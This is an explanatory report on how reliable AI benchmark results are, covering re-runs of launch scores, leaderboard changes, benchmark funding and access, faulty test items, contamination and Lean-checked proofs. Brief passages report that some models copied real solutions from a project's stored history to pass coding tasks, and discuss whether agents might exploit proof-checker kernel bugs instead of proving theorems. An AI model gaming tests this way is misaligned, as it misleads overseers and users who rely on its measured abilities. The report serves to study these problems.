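A tester repeating the larger ARC run from December would need 102,400 samples, OpenAI's method for choosing among them, and a model that OpenAI never sold. In an agentic test, the tester would also have to match the tools, time limits and simulated computer. Each difference can lower the score, and the drop can be especially large for a high-compute result, because the company used far more compute than ordinary settings allow.

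Outsiders can mismeasure models even on simple tests. Epoch AI measured scores of 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond for three older models, although random guessing would give 25%. The models often failed to write their answers in the required format, and Epoch AI gave no credit for those answers. When an outsider's score is lower than the company's, the reason may be that the company knew better how to run its own model.

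This is less of a problem when everybody uses the same software to run an agentic test, as results for the 2026 models suggest.

### Re-runs of GPT-6 Astra

Within a week of Astra's release, Artificial Analysis repeated several of the tests in OpenAI's launch table. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows such as updating customer records, the firm used 657 tasks that the benchmark's maker had kept private. The AutomationBench figures below are the share of workflows in which the model met every objective without breaking a rule. OpenAI seems to have reported the same measure. The DeepSWE figures come from Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

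| Test and model | OpenAI's launch table | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 41.6% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 28.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% |
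| DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 68% |
| DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 72% |

The AutomationBench scores agree to within 1.5 points, which is remarkably close for tasks with many steps. On Terminal-Bench, where a model works through a computer's command line, the outside scores put OpenAI's Astra 7.1 points ahead of Fable 5.1, compared with 2.1 in OpenAI's own table. Neither lead is very precise, because the test has only 66 tasks, each worth 1.5 points, and Artificial Analysis itself got 56% for Astra when it ran the test in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. There is no sign in these results that OpenAI exaggerated.

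DeepSWE is the exception: OpenAI's table puts Astra 1.4 points ahead of its predecessor, Sol, but Artificial Analysis found it four points behind. The benchmark has 113 tasks, so four points is between four and five tasks. The re-run therefore doesn't establish that Astra is worse at this kind of programming, but it does suggest that the lead OpenAI reported is noise.

Artificial Analysis also tested Astra on its own version of GDPval, the benchmark of professional work that OpenAI had left out of the launch post. Astra's rating was about 45 Elo points below Sol's, so Sol would win about 56% of comparisons between them. The gap was about 80 points when TNW reported it at launch, and may have narrowed because Artificial Analysis then adjusted the rating scale. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. It may have stopped too early, but the turn counts alone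 can't establish that.

### Rankings that change when the tests do

In OpenAI's launch table, Astra was 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Six days later, the two were tied for first place at 53, and Sol scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed the index twice in the meantime, and none of the models had improved.

In the first change, on 4 September, the firm dropped GPQA Diamond because scores on it were so high, and added two tests of professional work. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to 4. The second change brought in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, on which Astra does well, and the lead grew to 6 points. Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the index, so Astra's 19-point advantage over Sol on the new version accounts for 1.9 points of its overall lead.

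Artificial Analysis (2026) says it had planned these updates for months and held them back to keep the index stable during major releases. That would explain why the first change came a day after the launch, which might otherwise look suspicious. The firm also wanted more tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for companies to game, and it doubled their weight to 40%. These are good reasons, and the new tests are probably more informative about the best models than GPQA Diamond was. But a model's rank depends heavily on which tests are averaged. Version 5 of the index followed in the autumn. Artificial Analysis now lists Astra at 57, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists Fable 5.1 at 50, presumably on the same version. If so, Astra went from 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 to seven ahead, although neither model changed.

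Vals AI, which builds many of its own tests of work in fields such as finance and software, ranks the two models in the opposite order. On 6 October, Fable 5.1 had 65.83% on its main index and Astra 63.13%, according to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was first with 68.90%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Those three were not in OpenAI's launch table, so the result for Fable 5.1 is the one that bears on OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most intelligent model. Together, the two firms' results support calling Astra one of the two best models available at its launch, but not clearly the best.

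Epoch AI handles changing tests differently, with an index that places models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *o4-mini* lists the model as tied for 100th among 247, down from second of 107 when it came out in April 2025. It scores 145, and the best model scores 173.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, re-runs again gave mixed results. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it five points above the first Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra overtook Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59) but finished behind Claude Fable 5.2. It led the firm's test of interactive 3D scenes, with 1318 Elo points to Fable 5.2's 1271. That gap implies that human judges would prefer its scenes about 57% of the time.

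However, GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than its predecessor on the firm's index of programming agents. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol lost three points, mainly because it more often omitted key facts when answering questions about code. These results fit the complaints from programmers who tried GPT-6.2 Astra, and the 3D result fits the praise for its 3D work.

Small gaps between these models' scores mean little. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current index, several of them short, including three with 40, 66 and 70 tasks. A rough calculation puts the standard error of the whole index at somewhat under two points. The reasoning effort setting affects scores at least as much. Earlier in the autumn, Fable 5.1 scored from 58 to 66 depending on that setting (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

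Some of the marking is also open to question because AI models do it. For its test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, and these companies' models also lead the ranking. It uses all three to reduce the risk that a judge gives higher marks to models from its own company. That should stop any one company from gaining much, but all three judges could still give high marks to a style of report that a human client wouldn't like.

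### What outsiders can't re-run

Some of the most impressive scores belong to models or versions that the public can't use. Anthropic didn't release Claude Mythos 5, so independent testers had to use Claude Fable 5, the same model with safeguards. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026. For a time, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it four points ahead of every other model while noting that it was unavailable. OpenAI switched off Astra's production safeguards to test its ability to attack software, but the version it sells refuses to write such attacks. Government testers may get access to the unreleased versions, but an ordinary customer who repeated OpenAI's test would mostly measure Astra's refusals.

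Refusals can greatly lower a model's score on a test that has nothing to do with attacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how Fable 5's filters screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. If a filter flagged a prompt, the model refused, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in its place. Vals AI measured a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when it let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged prompts, which put Fable 5 in second place. When it counted each refusal as a wrong answer, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. The difference corresponds to about 75 of the 198 questions.

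Neither figure measures Fable 5's own ability in science, because the first includes another model's work and the second treats blocked questions as ones the model couldn't answer. The first is probably closer to what matters to a customer who has switched on the fallback. Artificial Analysis also included the fallback answers, which made up about 8% of the tasks in its index. A re-run may not stay valid for long, since Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time without changing the model.

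Anthropic also required every user of Fable 5 to let the company keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Testing the model under those terms could have spoiled ARC Prize's private puzzles for all later models. ARC Prize refused to send them and published no verified score for Fable 5, though it has since tested later Fable models.

A re-run can also confirm a score without showing how the model got it. Marcus cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued that o3 sometimes looked up an answer on the internet instead of working it out. The chain of thought might show whether it did, but OpenAI hides the raw version from ordinary customers. When o3 kept timing out at high effort, ARC Prize looked for the cause in running times and token counts. It found that wrong answers tended to take longer and use more tokens, but it did not find out why the model timed out.

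Re-runs are also expensive. At the price ARC Prize now uses, the larger o3 run cost $456,000 for 100 puzzles. The 12 runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $359,000. Few outsiders can spend that much on one model. Epoch AI relies on other organisations' results for some benchmarks because running them itself would be too expensive, and ARC Prize used credits from OpenAI for part of its April 2025 testing of o3.

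## Audits of the tests: leaked questions, privileged access and faulty items

A score can be misleading even when an outside tester reproduces it. The model's training data may have included the questions or answers, which researchers call contamination. The company may have seen parts of the test that its competitors haven't. Or the test may reject good answers, accept bad ones, or measure something other than its name suggests. Repeating the test won't reveal these problems, so someone has to examine the test itself and find out who has had access to it.

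### Who paid for FrontierMath

o3's score of about 25% on FrontierMath impressed people partly because the problems were unpublished. Epoch AI had the mathematicians who wrote them sign non-disclosure agreements, and told them not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors. Many of these mathematicians didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work and would receive most of the problems with their solutions.

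Epoch AI first acknowledged OpenAI's support in a version of its paper dated 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. An Epoch AI contractor objected to the secrecy in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and the dispute reached the press in January 2025. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Marcus had demanded that OpenAI disclose what advantage it had received and whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly.

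Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received only around the time of the o3 launch. Under the contract, Epoch AI was free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said Epoch AI should have insisted on openness.

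Whether the access raised o3's score is a separate matter. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and OpenAI said it had not used them to guide o3's development. Outsiders can't check either statement. Several people who replied to the forum post pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If the company scores many experimental models on the problems and keeps the training methods that produce the best results, the final model may do better on the test than on other mathematics of the same difficulty.

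Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that o3's score was "legit", meaning that OpenAI hadn't trained on the problems. He saw no incentive for OpenAI to lie about internal results. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen. The economist Paul Romer thought Glazer's view of incentives was naive. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that a company racing to dominate a market can profit from a lie that holds up only briefly.

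That is a good reason not to treat the score as verified, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated. o3's heavy use of computing could explain most of the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's later one without cheating. But the later test can't rule out cheating, because OpenAI already had most of the problems in it.

Epoch AI later arranged a weaker check than the one Glazer had described. It set aside 50 problems as a holdout set, but OpenAI would still receive the questions, without the solutions. Romer objected that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them. According to one reply to the forum post, Epoch AI's job adverts offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. At those rates, 50 solutions would cost at most $50,000. But buying the solutions would be deliberate fraud, and any of the mathematicians could expose it. The holdout set is more useful against accidents, such as solutions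 that slip into the training data unnoticed.

OpenAI also commissioned harder problems, presumably including those in Tier 4, where GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the same tier with no known access to the problems. A model can therefore do very well without privileged access, though access may have contributed to Astra's lead.

### Why o3 could train on ARC puzzles

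OpenAI also trained o3 on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, but the test's makers had published those puzzles for training. The public training set introduces a solver to the format and the basic ideas behind the puzzles, such as objects, symmetry and counting. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the answers to the training puzzles don't reveal the answers to the ones used for scoring. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had used 75% of the training set.

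Practice of this kind is legitimate, but it changes what the score means. The test is supposed to measure how well a solver handles unfamiliar puzzles, and they are less unfamiliar to a model that has practised on hundreds of similar ones. ARC Prize also reported that a large combination of programs from its own competition, which each use little computing power, could score 81% on a private set of puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with its smaller computing budget. Unlike o3, the competition programs were not general reasoning models, so a score in that range doesn't require one.

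ARC Prize's results also allow a rough check for leaked answers, because it ran o3 on 400 public evaluation puzzles, which anyone can find online, as well as on the 100 semi-private ones. With the smaller budget, o3 scored 82.8% on the public puzzles, 7.1 points higher than on the semi-private ones. With the larger budget, it scored 91.5%, which was 4.0 points higher. The margins of error for these gaps are about nine and seven points, so both could be due to chance. The public puzzles may also be slightly easier. Even if leaked answers explained both gaps, they would account for only a small part of o3's success.

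### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

A company can also mislead readers by testing a different version of the model from the one it releases. Meta was accused of this over Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. Briefly's *Yann LeCun* reports that many outside testers got results that didn't match Meta's. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle blamed differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. This could explain some of the gaps, since a model's scores can depend on which company hosts it.

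Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in an interview reported in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was so upset that he sidelined the whole generative AI group.

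LeCun may not have seen the testing himself. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that, by his own account, he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a different technology, and he considers language models a dead end. But his statement is specific and fits what outsiders had already found. The fudging may not have affected every test, since Epoch AI's score for Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond was close to Meta's.

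The best evidence about Meta's methods comes from LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale like Elo. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests themselves and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately before releasing Llama 4. LMArena publishes scores only for models that their makers release, so Meta could see how all 27 did and keep the weaker results private.

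Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI models, says that Meta tuned one version of Maverick for this leaderboard. When a user asked that version the time, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer.

Part of the rating gain from private testing is luck, as when a company reports the best of several effort settings. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts this effect at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point advantage raises the chance of winning a vote from 50% to 51.6%. Singh and colleagues had illustrated gains of 100 points or more, but in a simulation where they chose how widely the scores would vary. LMArena seems to be right that luck matters little in the long run.

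The other part of the gain comes from real differences between the versions, and new votes won't remove it. LMArena welcomes this because it sees the site as helping companies find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes may only have the most appealing style. In that case, choosing it from 27 candidates raises the rating without making the model more useful. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply skipped over this kind of cherry-picking, which he considered the most interesting point in the paper.

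The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it. Companies can use this data to train models that do better on the site. In the researchers' experiment, increasing the share of LMArena data in training from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result is little evidence of how live voters would respond. That objection is fair as to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that training on such data can help a model do better on LMArena-style questions.

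In another correction, LMArena says that open models appeared in 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. The difference is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that people can download but whose makers keep other parts private. These add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Most of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely, and they disclose both facts. LMArena says that every provider may test as many versions as LMArena's system can handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues had already explained that Cohere's private tests were part of their study.

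"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that LMArena publish every score and let each company test perhaps three private versions at once. LMArena instead promised that if a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The new votes would correct for a lucky score, but voters still wouldn't know how many other versions the company had rejected.

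### The programming tests that OpenAI gave up

In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a description of a software problem and has to write a fix that passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers pick 500 sound problems from an older collection. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

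OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. One needed the solution to contain a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gave the function a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description left out. One problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

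The 59.4% applies only to hard problems, which were more likely to be faulty. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If nobody could solve these without inside knowledge and all the others were sound, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best models were already close to that.

Some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its chain of thought mentioned a feature that was added to the software in a later version. These problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months.

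OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed them. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini needed only a problem's identification number. This is strong evidence that all three were trained on some of the problems. But OpenAI didn't report how many problems each model could reproduce, so readers can't tell how much contamination raised any model's score.

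OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an outsider's Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the required feature. One task's tests wrongly expected an "is not one of" function to behave like "is one of", because the original programmers had made that mistake and fixed it later.

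OpenAI eventually agreed. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and didn't name another.

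The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%. Weak tests that accept incomplete work explain part of the excess, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. Some models were also copying the real solution from the project's stored history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason. Faults can therefore make a score too low or too high, and the total doesn't show which effect is larger.

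### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Engineers can't review every benchmark by hand, so *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 as the auditor. The benchmarks came from the release reports of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 itself, and from a major research conference. Opus 4.7 checked the instructions, files and marking rules of 34,285 tasks for faults.

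It found that 25.7% of tasks had a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable as written. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and in safety and alignment (42.2%). Mathematics problems usually have one short answer that a program can check, whereas safety tests often rely on an AI judge or a complicated marking scheme.

People reviewed 56 of the major faults reported by the AI auditor, fully agreeing with 73% and at least partly agreeing with 91%. If the full-agreement rate applied to all the reported major faults, about 19% of tasks would have a confirmed one. But the auditor also misses faults. It clearly identified 14 of the 21 for which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed repairs. It seems reasonable to estimate that roughly a fifth to a quarter of tasks have a major fault, though the share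 in any single benchmark is very uncertain.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some models' ranks. For this analysis, the auditor could also read records of models' attempts at the tasks. If it tended to flag tasks as faulty because models had failed them, removing those tasks would raise scores even if the tasks were sound. Wang and colleagues ran a statistical check and concluded that failed attempts did not explain the additional findings.

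### Tests that measure something else

A benchmark can have correct answers and still measure the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Two benchmarks that measure reasoning should rank the models similarly, and should agree with each other more than with a benchmark that measures knowledge.

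Model rankings on one reasoning test matched rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. A results table published at a model's launch that includes several tests of each kind may therefore contain less independent evidence than its length suggests.

Reasoning and knowledge may still be different abilities. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and large models tend to be better at everything. Among schoolchildren aged five to 18, reading and arithmetic scores would also rise together, although the two are different skills. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. They also left out tests that involve more than one exchange, so their results may not apply to the long agentic tasks in recent launch posts.

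Their evidence about particular tests is stronger. BBQ is meant to detect social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ followed their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a commercial model, and a better score may only mean that the new model is better at reasoning.

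Tests with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by an AI judge, tended to rank models similarly even when they covered different subjects. In one analysis, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Safety tests on the same subject often ranked models differently, possibly because terms like "bias" and "refusal" each cover several kinds of behaviour.

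### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions secret helps prevent contamination, but it also hides their faults. An outsider could find the mistakes in SWE-Bench Pro within a day because the tasks were public. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 350 problems are public, according to Our World in Data, so outsiders have to trust Epoch AI to find errors in the rest.

Secrecy also doesn't stop a test from becoming too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that the top five models' scores were too close to separate reliably on nearly half of them. The private benchmarks were no better than the public ones, and the paper advises test makers not to rely on secrecy alone. The comparison is weak because only four of the 60 were private. More importantly, models can get top scores on a secret test by becoming good at the task, as they seem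 to have done with the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. Secrecy protects against memorised answers, which the study didn't measure directly.

Newly written questions avoid the problem for a while. For the Astra launch, OpenAI tested whether its models could exploit software vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. Astra came out on 3 September, so it is unlikely to have learned about them in training. But the test had only 20 vulnerabilities, so Astra's score of 39.0% has a standard error of about 11 points. The test will also go out of date, since later models may train on published accounts of the same vulnerabilities. To compare a new model fairly with an old one, a company then has to find new vulnerabilities and test both models on them, as OpenAI did with Astra and Sol.

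Hard new questions are also expensive. The reply that quoted Epoch AI's rates put the total cost of FrontierMath at between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. AI companies need such tests and can fund them, so writing new questions to prevent contamination can easily end in a company getting privileged access. Telling contributors and readers about the funding from the start would take very little effort.

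When test makers repair faulty tasks, scores can rise without any improvement in the models. The increases that Wang and colleagues found after removing flagged tasks were large enough that each repaired edition needs its own version number. Comparing old and new scores also requires running the older models again, which is expensive for long agentic tests and impossible once a company has withdrawn a model.

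A holdout set can reveal whether access to the other questions has helped, but it needs to be large. Suppose that OpenAI has the solutions to 250 FrontierMath problems and not to the other 50, and that a model is equally good at both groups and solves about 25%. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 6.7 points.

A gap of up to 13 points could easily be due to chance. If a model scored 25%, the holdout set would have an even chance of exposing training on the solutions only if that training accounted for about half the score. With 150 problems in each group, the margin would fall to about 10 points, but OpenAI would get 100 fewer solutions for its money.

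## Competition answers and solved research problems

A new mathematical proof avoids many of the problems that make test scores hard to trust. A mathematician can check it from the text alone, without knowing which model wrote it or how much computing the model used, whereas an outsider checking a test score needs the model, the tasks and the original settings. If nobody had solved the problem before, the model can't have found the answer in its training data.

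A proof reveals less about a model than a score does. It shows that the model solved one problem, perhaps with a lot of human help, but not how often the model fails at similar problems. Competitions fall somewhere in between, because every contestant gets the same short list of new problems, but someone has to grade the answers.

### Two gold-medal scores in July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Contestants from more than 100 countries get the same six problems, worth seven points each, and have two days to solve them. The answers are proofs that can run to several pages. According to Scientific American, AI systems failed badly at writing these proofs until 2025.

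OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 19 July | 21 July |
| Graders | Three former Olympiad medallists working for OpenAI | The Olympiad's official graders |
| Model | An experimental reasoning model | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
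| Availability | No release planned for several months | Selected testers first, subscribers later |

The choice of graders mattered because 35 points was exactly the threshold for gold, so losing one point for a gap in an argument would have meant silver. Google DeepMind's score is better established than OpenAI's because it came from the people who graded the students. But OpenAI also published its model's proofs, so any mathematician could look for mistakes that its graders had missed.

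OpenAI made its announcement on the day of the closing ceremony, two days before Google DeepMind, and got the first headlines. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that his company had waited because the organisers wanted the official checks to finish and the students to receive their applause first. OpenAI said that an organiser had asked it only to wait until after the ceremony. The difference in timing does not affect the evidence.

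Customers couldn't use either gold-medal model at the time. In August, Google released a faster version of Deep Think to subscribers, which by Google's own assessment reached only bronze level on the same problems. Google also said that the gold-medal version explored several solutions in parallel and had access to a collection of good solutions to other problems. Students have neither advantage, so an equal score doesn't mean the model and the student worked under the same conditions.

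### Ten Erdős problems that people had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom soon pointed out that GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. His site listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted his post, and Hassabis called the episode embarrassing. Months later, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cited the episode as a reason to scrutinise OpenAI's next claim.

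Checking the mathematics would not have exposed this mistake, because the solutions were correct. OpenAI's staff had treated "open" on a website as proof that no solution existed, when it meant only that one well-informed person hadn't seen one. An old solution is easy to miss if it is in an obscure journal or uses different terms for the same idea. GPT-5 had found papers that a specialist had missed, which was useful, and an accurate post could have said so.

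Checking is harder when a model reproduces a solution from its training data without citing it. The model may give no sign of this, so someone has to search the literature. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an independent advisory group of mathematicians, asks companies to do this search before they publish and to cite the first paper to introduce an idea, even if the model found it independently.

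OpenAI's next well-known Erdős result was new. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and in 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement has many more such pairs than a square grid. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model found one that does. This time Bloom was an author of a paper verifying the result. It is also easier to establish that a solution is new when the problem is this famous, since many mathematicians would have noticed an earlier one.

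### How Lean checks a proof

Graders can miss mistakes, and experts may need months to read a long proof, so AI companies often publish proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Mathematicians were using Lean well before recent AI results. In 2021, Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts.

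The work starts with a formal statement of the theorem, in which every term has an exact definition. A person or an AI then writes the proof, which can use anything in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by one of a few fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. A human reader might accept "it is easy to see that" in place of some steps, but the kernel has to check every step.

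Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a person has to. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. They might write that for every number N there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 186. This doesn't require p and q to be different, so Lean would accept a very short proof that uses any prime larger than N as both p and q, which makes the difference zero.

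Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can answer the second and third questions. The third matters because a changed definition somewhere in a large body of code could make the theorem trivially true.

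In 2026, AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without explicit instructions. The usual precaution is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner has also written a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

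A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written paper published with it is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Torres reports that three researchers, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, compared the company's written proof with its Lean proof and found that the two don't correspond. An AI that translates an argument into Lean can repair a gap or use a different argument. The theorem still holds, but the paper's explanation of why it holds may be wrong.

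### Prime gaps, polyhedra and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI released two results about prime numbers with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. The other result is about unusually large gaps between primes, where Astra improved a term in a bound that had stayed the same for more than 80 years.

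For both results, OpenAI published the proof, an abridged version of the model's reasoning and material for verifying the work, but it was vague about what people had contributed. It wrote that Astra "helped establish" the bound of 186, which could mean anything from a useful suggestion to nearly the whole proof.

On 24 November, OpenAI published solutions to two problems in linear programming. Huiberts calls them "the two big open problems in optimization" in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity, such as profit, under limits written as linear inequalities. The allowed solutions form a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, called a polyhedron, and if there is a best solution, one can normally be found at a corner. The simplex method, a standard way of solving such problems, moves from corner to corner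 along the edges.

In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that the shortest path between any two corners of a polytope never has more edges than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is the distance between opposite corners. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. This left open the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, in which the limit can be any fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions.

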